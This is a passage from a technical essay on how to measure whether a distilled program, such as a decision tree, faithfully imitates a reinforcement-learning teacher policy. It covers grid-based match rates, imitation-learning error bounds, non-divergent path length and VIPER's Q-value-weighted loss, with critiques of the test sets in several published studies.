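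The added laps changed both the amount and the kind of data. Giving the search extra laps driven by the teacher would have separated the two effects. I expect these would have helped little, since a teacher driving the same track again mostly revisits the same states.

### Grid scores and returns on two small tasks

Dataset aggregation is not always necessary. Dahlin and colleagues used plain behavioural cloning and left more advanced methods to later work, yet many of their trees earned about as much return as the teacher. They also compared two fidelity measures with the returns the trees earned.

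One measure was the action-match rate on a grid. The other compared value functions. A policy's value function $V(s)$ is the return expected when the policy starts from state $s$ and stays in control. Dahlin and colleagues estimated it by running teacher and tree separately from each of $m$ starting states, and then computed

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\big(V_N(s) - V(s)\big)^2}}{\max_s |V(s)|}$$

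where $V_N$ is the teacher's value function and $V$ is the tree's. Unlike a match rate on fixed states, this error reflects what happens when the tree is in control. The divisor comes from the tree, though, so two trees' errors may not be on quite the same scale.

Dahlin and colleagues' hill-climbing task was MountainCar, which has two state variables, position and velocity. The car loses one point for every step it takes to reach the hilltop, up to 200 steps. The teacher reached the top in all 100 test episodes, with an average return of −154. They then recorded 1,500 teacher episodes and balanced the data so that each of the three actions appeared equally often, which left 167,085 states. At 154 steps an episode, the recording would have held about 231,000 states, so balancing apparently removed more than a quarter of them. The training data therefore no longer matched the distribution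 of states the teacher visited.

They fitted ordinary and soft decision trees of depths 2 to 9. They measured the match rate on a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities, the value-function error from 400 starting states, and the return over 100 ordinary episodes.

For ordinary trees, the match rate rose with depth, and the value-function error rose slightly. Trees of depth 7 or more equalled or slightly beat the teacher's return. For soft trees, the match rate peaked at depth 5, and that tree's return was statistically close to the teacher's. The error hardly changed with depth. Dahlin and colleagues concluded that the match rate predicted return better than the error did on this task.

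It is surprising that an error based on returns predicts return so poorly. This may be partly because the error penalises improvement. If the teacher takes 150 steps from some state, a tree that takes 140 adds as much to the error as one that takes 160. The deepest ordinary trees slightly outperformed the teacher, so some of their error may have come from doing better. The starting states also differed. Ordinary episodes start at rest, in about a ninth of the position range, whereas the 400 grid states covered the full range of both variables.

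The second task was CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The teacher managed all 200 in every test episode. Nearly all the ordinary trees did too, including one with only six parameters, and their match rate was about the same at every depth. The value-function error mostly fell with depth up to depth 8, though there was little left to gain in return. For soft trees, neither measure followed return closely. (It is unclear how many starting states the error used here. The text gives five steps per variable, or 625 states, but the plot's caption gives twenty, which would be 160,000.)

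Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the grid may be the cause. Each CartPole episode starts with all four variables within 0.05 of zero, while the grid covered cart positions from −2.4 to 2.4 and pole angles of up to 12 degrees either way. A good controller may rarely reach many of those states, so agreement there would have little effect on return.

The grid was too narrow for velocity, however. Dahlin and colleagues limited both velocities to between −0.05 and 0.05. In the standard version of the task, each action pushes a cart of about one kilogram with a force of 10 newtons for 0.02 seconds, which changes its velocity by about 0.2. That is twice the width of the grid's velocity range, so two successive states in a real run can't both lie inside the grid. At least about half the states in every run were therefore outside the grid, and much of the grid probably consisted of states that no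 run would reach.

The study used only one teacher per task and two kinds of tree, so it doesn't show which measure is better in general. It does show that a grid score depends on the ranges chosen, and that those ranges need to be checked against real runs.

### Test frames from the training episodes

Each state in the third task, CarRacing, is an image of $96 \times 96$ pixels, which has too many dimensions for a grid. Dahlin and colleagues instead recorded the teacher driving and split the frames at random, 90 per cent for fitting and 10 per cent for validation. They trained one teacher for each of three tracks and another for all three together. The students were ordinary trees and kernel machines. The kernel machines choose an action by comparing a new frame with stored ones.

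On single tracks, trees of depth 16 or more matched the teacher on nearly every validation frame. A tree of depth 20 matched it on more than 99 per cent of frames from the three tracks combined, and most of the kernel machines scored 100 per cent. These students also equalled the teacher's return, while kernel machines that matched the teacher on about 60 per cent of frames or fewer were unusable as drivers.

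The validation frames came from the same episodes as the training frames. The frames just before and after each validation frame were most likely in the training set, and would have looked almost the same. A student could therefore score well by memorising the recording.

The overlap may have been even greater. Ten episodes gave 2,310 frames on the elliptical track, 2,500 on the square one and 3,320 on the zigzag, all multiples of ten. In the combined experiment, four episodes on each track gave 4,068 frames, a multiple of four. The car always started at rest from the same point, and these are the totals one would expect if the teacher drove every lap of a given track identically. In that case, almost every validation frame had an exact copy in the training set.

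The returns don't remove the doubt, because those laps started from the same point too. If the simulator and both policies are deterministic, a program that copies every action repeats the teacher's lap exactly. Testing on the states the program visits is then the same as testing on the teacher's, and neither test shows what the program would do after a small disturbance. Starting some test episodes from other points on the track would have been a harder test. If the episodes do vary, the minimum precaution is to keep whole episodes, rather than single frames, out of the training set.

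### Fidelity scores in recent papers

Dahlin and colleagues described their test states in enough detail for a reader to find these problems, but some recent papers don't. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, define fidelity as the action-match rate, an average over a set of states $S$. They credit the formula to *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025), which introduced SILVER, a method that builds readable policies from Shapley values. Shapley values divide the credit for a policy's output among its inputs.

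The formula is $F(\mu)$ with every state in $S$ equally likely, so its meaning depends on what $S$ contains. Qian and Zhao define $S$ only as the set of possible states. Their teachers play Atari games from stacks of four $84 \times 84$-pixel images, and there are too many possible stacks to sum over, so they must have used a sample. They describe the published scores as averages over 100 episodes but do not say whether the teacher or the readable policy played those episodes.

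They also do not say how they averaged agreement across episodes. Suppose the two policies agree on 95 per cent of the states in an episode of 1,000 steps and on 50 per cent in one of 100 steps. Averaging the two episodes' rates gives 72.5 per cent, while pooling all the states gives 90.9 per cent.

The paper's most interesting result is hard to interpret without knowing which policy was playing when the states were collected. In the game Road Runner, a decision tree matched its teacher in only 54.7 per cent of states but earned a higher return. If the tree was playing, it departed from the teacher's choice on nearly half of its own moves and still did better. If the teacher was playing, we can't tell from this figure how often the tree departed from the teacher's choices in its own games.

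It is clearer which states Qian and Zhao used for fitting. For each pair of actions, they looked for one state near the boundary between the two, judging by its Shapley values, and labelled it with the teacher's action. This gave 36 states for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 in Road Runner. Such a set consists mainly of states where the teacher's choice is expected to change, and includes almost none of the ordinary states that make up most of a game.

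In ReShap, Qian and colleagues replaced these boundary states with every state the teacher visited in 1,000 recorded episodes per environment. This makes the training distribution clear, but not the test distribution. They use the same formula and define $S$ as the state space, but do not say which states they used for the scores or whether they kept any out of fitting.

On LunarLander, where the controller must land a small spacecraft, Qian and colleagues' decision tree matched one teacher in 78.0 per cent of states. They scored the full tree, not the shortened version they printed. A tree that can grow without limit will match its teacher in almost every state it was fitted on, so 78.0 per cent suggests that they either limited the tree's size or tested it on states other than those it was fitted on.

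Knowing which states the fidelity scores came from would help to explain another odd result. Logistic regression, a simpler model that computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, matched the same teacher less often than the tree did, in 73.0 per cent of states. Yet it earned 198.4 per cent of the teacher's return, while the tree earned only 45.6 per cent. If the scores come from the teacher's states, the tree may have done much worse in the states it reached by itself. If they come from each student's own states, the two scores were measured on different sets of states and can't be ranked. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one, which is reasonable for choosing a controller but leaves the fidelity scores hard to interpret.

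The artificial-life study *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* is much more explicit about separating training and test data. Its simulated creatures live on a grid, eat grass and choose among five actions. Each creature's network receives a percept, eleven numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the nearby grass and other creatures and the creature's own energy and age. For each of 243 networks, the researchers computed the action for 1,024 random percepts, used 512 to find a formula and tested the formula on the other 512.

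In one preliminary example, the formula chose the wrong action on only three of 512 random percepts. It sends the creature left, up or right, whichever direction has the most grass, unless the creature's age is larger than all three grass readings, in which case the creature goes down. If the percepts are uniformly random, age is the largest of the four numbers a quarter of the time. For a young creature surrounded by grass, age would almost never be the largest, so the test may give the rule for going down far more weight than it has in the creature's life.

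Other inputs probably differ too. The map has 4,624 cells, at most 61 creatures can live on it once breeding begins, and each can see only seven cells away. A creature will often see no others, and its four inputs for other creatures will then all be 0. A uniform draw almost never gives four zeros. The researchers state that they drew percepts uniformly to train the transformer network that writes the formulas, but for the creatures they say only that the percepts were random. They give no match rate for percepts that the creatures met while alive. This second test would have been easy to run, since the simulation already produces those percepts and the researchers could have recorded some of them.

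## How small disagreements change a whole run

A match rate scores each decision separately, but in a real run every action affects the next state. If the program steers slightly left where the teacher would have gone straight, it must choose its next action from a state that may be missing from its training data, which makes a second mistake more likely than the first. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robots that learn from demonstrations, where early mistakes take the robot outside the demonstrated states and the errors compound.

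### From one step to a whole run

Suppose the teacher is in control for $T$ steps, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the program would have chosen a different action at step $t$. The chance of at least one disagreement can't exceed the sum of these chances:

$$P(\text{any disagreement in } T \text{ steps}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t = T\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average disagreement rate per step. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 200$ the bound is 2, which is no information at all, because every probability is at most 1.

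If the errors were independent, the share of runs without any disagreement would be $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent. But errors tend to cluster, and the same match rate of 99 per cent is compatible with very different results:

| How the disagreements are distributed | Runs with no disagreement |
|---|---|
| Independently, 1% at each step | 13% |
| Exactly two in every run | 0% |
| At every step of 1% of runs, and nowhere else | 99% |

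The bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. To guarantee that 90 per cent of 200-step runs contain no disagreement, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.0005, or one disagreement in 2,000 decisions. The teacher's lap of Aalborg takes roughly 5,500 decisions, so the same guarantee would require at most one disagreement in 55,000 decisions, or one in ten laps.

### How much return the program can lose

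The classical results are about the return that a program loses by imitating its teacher imperfectly. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that for behavioural cloning this loss can grow with the square of the length of the run. Let $J_N$ be the teacher's expected return and $J$ the program's, and suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Then

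$$J_N - J \le T^2\varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ measured on the teacher's states, as before. One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of any disagreement, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. The other comes from the damage, since after the first disagreement the program may lose up to 1 on each remaining step. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 200$ the bound is 400, twice the most that any run can earn. With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ it is 20, a tenth of the maximum.

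The bound is pessimistic, but in the worst case the loss really does grow this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. Given the correct previous item, it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the expected number of mistakes is

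$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 200$ this comes to about 76 mistakes, compared with 2 when the model always sees the correct previous item. This happens, for example, when the task is to keep repeating whichever of two symbols came last. After one slip, the model repeats the wrong symbol until it slips again.

Some tasks are more forgiving. If a car drifts towards the edge of a wide road, a good driver can bring it back within a second or two. Ross and colleagues capture this with a number $u$, the largest drop in Q-value that one wrong action can cause. In other words, $u$ is the most return that the program can lose by choosing one action itself if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Their bound is

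$$J_N - J \le uT\varepsilon'$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the disagreement rate on the states the program visits when it is in control.

The proof uses a series of mixed runs in which the program acts for the first $t$ steps and the teacher finishes. The teacher controls the whole run when $t = 0$, and the program does when $t = T$. Giving the program one more step changes the return only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ changes gives the bound. If $u = 5$, $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and $T = 200$, the loss is at most 10. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is no better than the first one.

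The two error rates can differ widely. In the earlier example of a program that was unreliable near the edge of the track, the disagreement rate was 1.6 per cent on the teacher's laps but 12.8 per cent on the program's own. Dataset aggregation, which adds the program's own states to the training data, is designed to reduce the second rate. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies the bound up to an added constant. The error rate in that version is the lowest that any policy in the search space achieves on all the collected states, so it stays high if none of them can imitate the teacher well. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), which suits linear models better than searches over trees or programs.

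### When the length of the run drops out

For more than a decade, many researchers took the $T^2$ bound as a reason to prefer dataset aggregation to behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this conclusion was too broad. Instead of adding up errors step by step, they used the chance $P_{\text{diff}}$ that a run contains any disagreement:

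$$J_N - J \le R_{\max}\,P_{\text{diff}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the most reward a run can earn. This recovers the old bound if $R_{\max} = T$ and $P_{\text{diff}}$ is as large as $T\varepsilon$. But if all the disagreements fall in 1 per cent of runs, as in the last row of the table, $P_{\text{diff}}$ is only 0.01 and the loss is at most 2 points out of 200.

Another advantage of $P_{\text{diff}}$ is that it is the same whichever policy is in control. Up to the first disagreement, the two policies take the same actions, so they face the same states with the same probabilities. Foster and colleagues can therefore estimate $P_{\text{diff}}$ from the teacher's runs and apply the estimate to the program's runs.

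They then proved a guarantee for behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the teacher's recorded actions low probability. If the teacher is deterministic and belongs to the set $\Pi$ of policies that the algorithm searches, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J_N - J \le 8R_{\max}\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set and $n$ is now the number of recorded runs. With a million candidates, 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the loss is at most 14 per cent of $R_{\max}$, whether a run lasts 200 steps or 5,500.

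The assumption that the teacher is in $\Pi$ is a problem for distillation, because a large network will seldom have an exact copy among short programs. A deterministic program gets an infinite logarithmic loss if it misses a single recorded action, so the method amounts to finding a program that matches all of them. Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the loss did not grow with the length of the run. But their students were networks with the same architecture as the teacher, which ensured that the assumption held.

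*Misspecification* is the usual term for a search space that does not contain the teacher. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) stresses that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the resulting error. It also brings back the dependence on $T$. If the best program in the search space disagrees with the teacher on a share $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of steps, Foster and colleagues give a bound of order

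$$R_{\max}T\left(\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \varepsilon_{\text{apx}}\right)$$

for cloning that minimises the number of mismatches, and in general no tighter bound is possible. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

A stricter measure of misspecification, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole runs, can avoid the factor of $T$, the length of the run. This doesn't help with deterministic programs, because the divergence is infinite if the teacher sometimes takes an action that the program never would in the same situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) warns that results in this area often use incomparable definitions of error, and that converting between them often adds a factor of $T$. So a claim that behavioural cloning is "horizon-free" (independent of $T$) is of little use for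 a distilled program without knowing which definition of error it uses.

### Continuous actions

All these bounds count exact matches, which makes sense for a choice between left and right but not for a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner can approximate a smooth function to within about $1/n$ from $n$ exact samples and still have an expected mismatch rate of 100 per cent. Such a program's outputs are very close to the teacher's on every input but almost never exactly equal to them.

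What matters then is whether small differences die out. Suppose the program's error pushes its run 0.01 further from the teacher's at every step, and the system multiplies the existing gap by a factor $g$:

$$\text{gap}_{t+1} = g \cdot \text{gap}_t + 0.01$$

If $g = 0.9$, the gap never exceeds 0.1. If $g = 1.05$, it reaches about 3,500 after 200 steps. A real system would hit some physical limit long before then, but the program's run would no longer resemble the teacher's.

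It would be natural to expect trouble only in systems that are already unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this is wrong. They construct a family of control problems in which small disturbances die out exponentially, both when the system runs without control and when the teacher controls it. A learner can imitate the teacher closely on the teacher's own states. Yet for any smooth, deterministic imitator, there is a problem in the family where the loss is at least a constant times

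$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \text{cap}\}$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the size of error achievable on the teacher's states with $n$ recorded runs, and the cap depends on how smooth the imitator is. Over 200 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 17,000.

The construction uses two systems, each with its own teacher. Each teacher keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recorded runs which system it has. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either teacher. If the learner imitates a teacher, it may destabilise the system it actually has.

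Much distillation work falls outside this theorem. The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't interact with the system or the teacher, whereas someone distilling a network usually has both the simulator and the network. It also covers only imitators that are smooth and use only the current state, which excludes decision trees, because their outputs jump, and the TORCS acceleration program, because it uses past readings. However, Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if a system is unstable without control, a learner with only recorded runs can't avoid exponential error growth in the worst case, whatever kind of policy it uses.

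Two results are more encouraging. If the teacher's runs are spread widely enough over the possible states, plain cloning limits error growth. And if the system is stable with the program in control, and the program's output doesn't change too sharply between neighbouring states, the lost return is at most a constant times the summed distance between the program's and teacher's outputs on the teacher's states. For continuous control, testing whether the effect of a small disturbance fades as the program runs is therefore useful, alongside measuring the program's average error.

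### Non-divergent path length

The bounds so far limit lost return, but a program can earn the same return as the policy and still behave differently. In CartPole, for example, every controller that keeps the pole up for the full 200 steps earns the same return, whether it holds the cart near the centre or lets it drift slowly to one side.

Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, proposed a measure of how long the behaviour itself stays the same. The non-divergent path length (NPL) is the number of steps from the start of a run before program and teacher first choose different actions. For a recorded run $\tau$ with states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, it is

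$$\text{NPL}(e \mid \tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[e(s_n) = a_n \text{ for every } n \le t\big]$$

where $e(s_n)$ is the program's action in state $s_n$. Each step counts only if it and all earlier steps match. Dropping the condition on earlier steps would give the ordinary number of matching actions.

The difference is easy to see in two 100-step paths:

| | Steps that differ | Steps that match | Action-match rate | NPL |
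|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1–10 | 11–100 | 90% | 0 |
| Path B | 91–100 | 1–90 | 90% | 90 |

On path A, all 90 matches come after the program would have left the teacher's path. They show what the program would do in states the teacher reached, but the program might never reach those states on its own. On path B, the program would have reproduced the first 90 steps exactly, at least in a simulator without randomness.

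The average NPL can also vary widely at the same match rate. Every row in the earlier table had a match rate of 99 per cent over 200 steps. With independent errors, the average NPL is about 86. If all the disagreements fall in 1 per cent of runs, it is 198. With exactly two disagreements in every run, it can be anything from 0 to 198, depending on when the first one occurs.

### Why it does not matter who drives

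Match rates depend heavily on whether the evaluator uses states from the teacher's runs or the program's. But Abdelzad and colleagues proved that if both policies are deterministic, the expected NPL is the same either way.

As with $P_{\text{diff}}$, both policies face the same states with the same probabilities until the first disagreement, so the chance that the first $t$ actions all match is the same whichever policy is in control. The expected NPL is the sum of these chances over $t$, so it is also the same. Abdelzad and colleagues extend the argument to runs that end early, for instance because the pole falls over.

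An evaluator can estimate the program's expected NPL from recordings of the teacher, without ever putting the program in control, as long as the recordings start from the same distribution of states as the runs of interest. Each run yields a single number, so if the runs are independent, the usual formula for the standard error applies. This avoids a problem with match rates, which look more precise than they are because neighbouring states are nearly identical.

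Very different sets of runs can have the same average NPL. If half the runs diverge immediately and half last all 200 steps, the average is 100, the same as if every run diverged after step 100. For a question about a fixed number of steps, the share of runs that get that far without diverging is more useful. In slides on their work, Abdelzad and colleagues give the example of checking that a pole stays within 10 degrees of upright for 100 steps. The relevant figure is the share of runs with an NPL of at least 100.

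The first disagreement can also serve as a warning while a policy is running. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider a learner that has recordings from one environment but must act in another. It collects several policies that match the teacher's recorded actions, lets one of them act, and stops as soon as any of the others would act differently. They prove that the number of extra policies needed doesn't depend on the length of the run. About 20, chosen suitably at random, are enough to keep the average miss rate at 5 per cent on the sample of runs used to choose them. A miss is a run where a given rival policy, which could be the teacher, departs from the acting one before the learner stops. Misspecification is again the weak point for distilled programs, because it may be that no program matches all the recorded actions. The paper includes a version for that case,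 but its guarantees weaken as the mismatch grows.

### Experiments on CartPole, MountainCar and Pong

Abdelzad and colleagues wanted to distill networks into decision trees that a verifier could analyse. They first compared distillation methods on CartPole, with a deep Q-network as the teacher. The methods were plain behavioural cloning, DAgger and VIPER, a version of DAgger that favours states where the choice of action matters more. All of them had the same total amount of training data. The team repeated each distillation ten times and estimated the error rate up to each step from 10,000 runs.

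The DAgger and VIPER trees made far more errors than the cloned trees, and their errors clearly peaked before step 20. This matters for verification because an earlier proof about a VIPER tree on CartPole covered only the first 10 steps, which are within the range where the peaks occurred. Cloning did even better when the training runs stopped after 40 steps.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the TORCS experiments, where the search failed when it had only the teacher's lap, because the two studies measured different things. Verma and colleagues needed a program that could complete a lap, which includes recovering from its own mistakes. Abdelzad and colleagues measured agreement, mostly near the start of the run. With a fixed amount of data, each recovery example replaces one from the teacher's normal path, and a tree of limited depth has to fit both. This probably explains at least part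 of the early peaks.

Their own method, non-divergent imitation, trains only on the part of each run before the tree goes wrong:

1. Draw 25 new starting states and record the teacher's action in each.
2. Follow every stored teacher run from its start until the latest tree disagrees with it, extending the run with the teacher if necessary.
3. Train a new tree on the steps up to and including that disagreement.
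4. Repeat for 40 rounds and keep the tree with the highest estimated NPL.

When the training data left out the disagreement itself, which is one step per run, the trees had a much lower NPL, probably because the data grew too slowly.

They tested the method on CartPole, MountainCar and the video game Pong, repeating each experiment 50 times. They compared it with behavioural cloning on the same number of state–action pairs, taken in order from complete teacher runs. Trees could be up to 12 levels deep for CartPole and Pong, and 5 for MountainCar.

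| Task | Non-divergent imitation | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Higher NPL, with a lead that grew over the rounds | NPL fell as more data arrived, while the trees kept growing |
| CartPole | Higher NPL, by a smaller margin | NPL also rose |
| Pong | NPL still rising after 40 rounds | NPL fell to near zero |

The new method also needed less data from the teacher and generally produced smaller trees for a given NPL.

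The improvement is convincing, but the comparison leaves its cause unclear. After 40 rounds, non-divergent imitation had used 1,000 starting states, while cloning used complete runs and so took the same number of pairs from far fewer starts. In the second round of Pong, the cloned tree was trained on about 133 pairs, less than a tenth of a complete game of about 1,600 steps. Some of the gain may therefore come from the variety of starting states rather than from stopping at the first disagreement. Cloning from many short runs of fixed length, as in the first CartPole comparison, would have been a useful control in all three tasks.

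The main experiments also left out DAgger and VIPER, and measured NPL, tree size and data but not return. Leaving out return matters because the method doesn't train a tree on what to do after it has left the teacher's path, so a tree could follow the teacher for a long time and then fail badly.

### A ceiling from missing inputs

In Pong, the teacher sees four consecutive colour images of $210 \times 160$ pixels. Following VIPER, Abdelzad and colleagues gave the trees only seven whole numbers computed from those images. Different game situations can produce the same seven numbers, and if the teacher acts differently in those situations, no training method can make a tree match the teacher in all of them.

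Suppose several situations produce the same seven numbers, and the teacher moves up in 60 per cent of them and down in the rest. A tree does best by always moving up, which matches the teacher 60 per cent of the time. If a run contains ten such points and the situations are independent, the chance of matching at all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 per cent. The tree may still play well, as Abdelzad and colleagues point out, but its NPL will be short.

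These conflicts also help to explain why cloning got worse with more data. Longer recordings contain more of them, and the trees grew larger to fit them. The same limit affects any program that uses fewer inputs than its teacher, such as the TORCS acceleration program, which uses two of the 29 sensors. An evaluator can estimate the highest agreement with the teacher that a program can reach by grouping recorded states that look identical to the program and checking how often the teacher's action varies within a group.

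### Where the measure misleads

NPL does not account for how serious the first disagreement is. When a pole starts almost upright, it may hardly matter whether the first push goes left or right. A program that differs from the teacher on that push and agrees on the next 199 has an NPL of 0. One that copies five actions and then lets the pole fall has an NPL of 5. For most purposes the first program is the better imitation, especially if its run soon rejoins the teacher's. NPL is therefore better for measuring how long two runs are certain to be the same than for ranking programs by overall similarity.

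NPL also fails when the teacher chooses at random. The teacher in the earlier left-right example agrees with itself only 58 per cent of the time. If it chose this way at every step, its average NPL against itself would be about 1.4. Foster and colleagues have the same problem with $P_{\text{diff}}$, which is not zero when they compare a random policy with itself, so they switch to a distance between probability distributions.

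For continuous actions, exact NPL is almost always 0, so the evaluator has to count outputs as matching when they differ by less than some arbitrary tolerance. But the proof that it doesn't matter which policy controls the run depends on both policies taking exactly the same action, and with a tolerance they may not. Small permitted differences can add up, as in the example where the gap grew by 5 per cent a step. A program could stay within tolerance on every state of the teacher's recorded run, and so get the maximum NPL, while its own run reached completely different states. An evaluator who uses a tolerance therefore has to measure NPL on both policies' runs and report the two figures separately.

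## Weighting disagreements by what they cost

An action-match rate counts fatal and harmless mistakes equally. A racing program's score drops by one decision whether it turns into a wall or steers slightly left of the teacher's line on an empty straight. The non-divergent path length has the same weakness. An alternative is to weight each disagreement by the return it loses.

### The cost of one action

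Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built their distillation method VIPER around such a weighting. Their loss for a program $e$ in state $s$ is

$$\ell(s) = V_N(s) - Q_N(s, e(s))$$

where $V_N$ is the teacher's value function and $Q_N(s, e(s))$ is the teacher's Q-value for the program's action. If the teacher would earn 100 from here, and 90 after the program's action, the loss is 10. If the program picks the teacher's own action, the loss is 0.

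Bastani and colleagues proved that these losses add up exactly to the return that the program loses over a whole run:

$$J_N - J = T\,\mathbf{E}_{s \sim d}\big[\ell(s)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of states the program visits, and the other symbols are as in the earlier bounds. The reasoning resembles the proof with mixed runs, since letting the program act for one more step changes the expected return by the average loss at that step. Adding up these changes gives an equation, whereas Ross and colleagues got a bound because they replaced each change with an upper limit $u$.

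The value-function error of Dahlin and colleagues also compares returns, but only for whole runs, whereas VIPER's loss shows which decisions caused the difference.

### Always left and always right

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the worse of two programs has the higher match rate. A small version has seven positions in a row, numbered −3 to 3, and runs of at most 12 steps. The agent starts at 0 and can move left, right or down. Moving down from position −2 earns 12 points, and reaching position 3 earns 11.5. Nothing else earns points, and trying an unavailable move ends the run.

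The teacher goes left twice and then down, for 12 points. One program always goes left and the other always goes right.

| Program | Position | Teacher's choice | Return lost by the program's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | Left | 0 |
| | −1 | Left | 0 |
| | −2 | Down | 12 |
| | −3 | Left | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | Left | 0 |
| | 1 | Left | 0 |
| | 2 | Left | 0.5 |
| | 3 | Right | 0 |

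"Always left" disagrees with the teacher once and earns nothing, while "always right" disagrees three times and earns 11.5. The first two disagreements of "always right" lose nothing because the teacher would still have time to walk back and collect the 12 points if it took over. For each program, the losses add up to the gap between its return and the teacher's, as the lemma requires.

In the general version, the row runs from $-k$ to $k$, the run lasts up to $T = 3(k+1)$ steps, and the two prizes are $T$ and slightly less than $T$. With $k = 99$, "always left" disagrees on one step in 300 and earns nothing, while "always right" disagrees on 99 steps in 300 and earns almost the maximum. (The published proof puts the second share at $1 - 1/T$, apparently overlooking that the run ends after $k+1$ steps. The ranking is the same either way.)

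The lemma holds only when the loss is measured on the states the program visits. The teacher's run passes through positions 0, −1 and −2, and a single step to the right from any of them loses no reward, because the teacher could still turn back. "Always right" therefore has a loss of 0 on the teacher's states. The loss would still be 0 if position 3 gave no reward and the program earned no points.

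### Critical states

A critical state is one where a wrong action costs much of the remaining return. The extreme case, and the one that Bastani and colleagues describe, is a state where it forfeits all later reward, as when a controller lets a pole fall. VIPER tries to make a decision tree accurate in such states. It collects data as DAgger does, but before fitting each new tree it resamples the data, drawing each state with probability proportional to

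$$w(s) = V_N(s) - \min_a Q_N(s, a)$$

which is the damage that the worst possible action would do. Suppose the Q-values of three actions are 100, 98 and 20 in one state and 100, 99 and 98 in another. The weights are 80 and 2, so VIPER draws the first state 40 times as often. The tree-fitting algorithm itself needs no change.

The weight is cruder than the loss because it doesn't depend on which wrong action the program takes. In the first state, choosing the action worth 98 loses only 2 points, but in training that mistake counts as much as choosing the action worth 20.

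A single disastrous action that no sensible program would choose can make an ordinary state look critical. In the seven-position example, moving down from anywhere except −2 ends the run with no reward, so the worst Q-value is 0 and the weight is 12 at every position from −2 to 2. Multiplying mismatches by weights gives 12 for "always left" and 36 for "always right", the same wrong order as the match rate. The order is correct only if the minimum ignores unavailable moves.

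The weighting seems to help in practice. On Pong, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with ordinary DAgger by the size of the smallest tree that reached a given score. To reach the maximum score of 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. To reach 20, they needed 127 and 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER prioritizes critical states. The comparison doesn't measure how often either tree chose the teacher's action, though, and in CartPole experiments by Abdelzad and colleagues, VIPER's trees disagreed with the teacher far more often than cloned trees did.

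### Where the Q-values come from

The lemma assumes the teacher's true Q-values, but a Q-network only estimates them, and its errors carry over into the loss. Suppose the network scores two actions at 10.1 and 10.0, and each score may be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. By these estimates, choosing the second action instead of the first reduces the expected return by 0.1, but the true reduction could be anywhere from −0.9 to 1.1.

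The errors are probably largest for actions that the teacher rarely takes and states that only the program reaches, which is also where the loss depends on them most. Many Q-networks also learn discounted returns. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, so a mistake that ends the run much later appears to do almost no harm.

The evaluator can use the lemma to check the Q-values by running both policies, measuring the difference in return, and comparing it with the sum of the losses over the program's runs. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the Q-values are wrong. If the simulator can restart from any state, the evaluator can also estimate the Q-values without the network, by taking the program's action, letting the teacher finish the run, and averaging the return over many repeats.

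In small problems, you can compute Q-values from a model. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) does this for a busy language-model service that has to decide when to lower the quality of its answers. The teacher is the solution of a simplified model of the service, not a trained network. The paper fits a decision tree to the teacher and scores the tree by the extra cost of its choices, weighted by how often each state occurs. Those frequencies come from the teacher's policy, so the score may differ from the extra cost when the tree is in control. The paper sensibly simulates the tree as well to estimate its cost and delays.

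Networks trained by policy-gradient methods have no Q-function. For these, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action:

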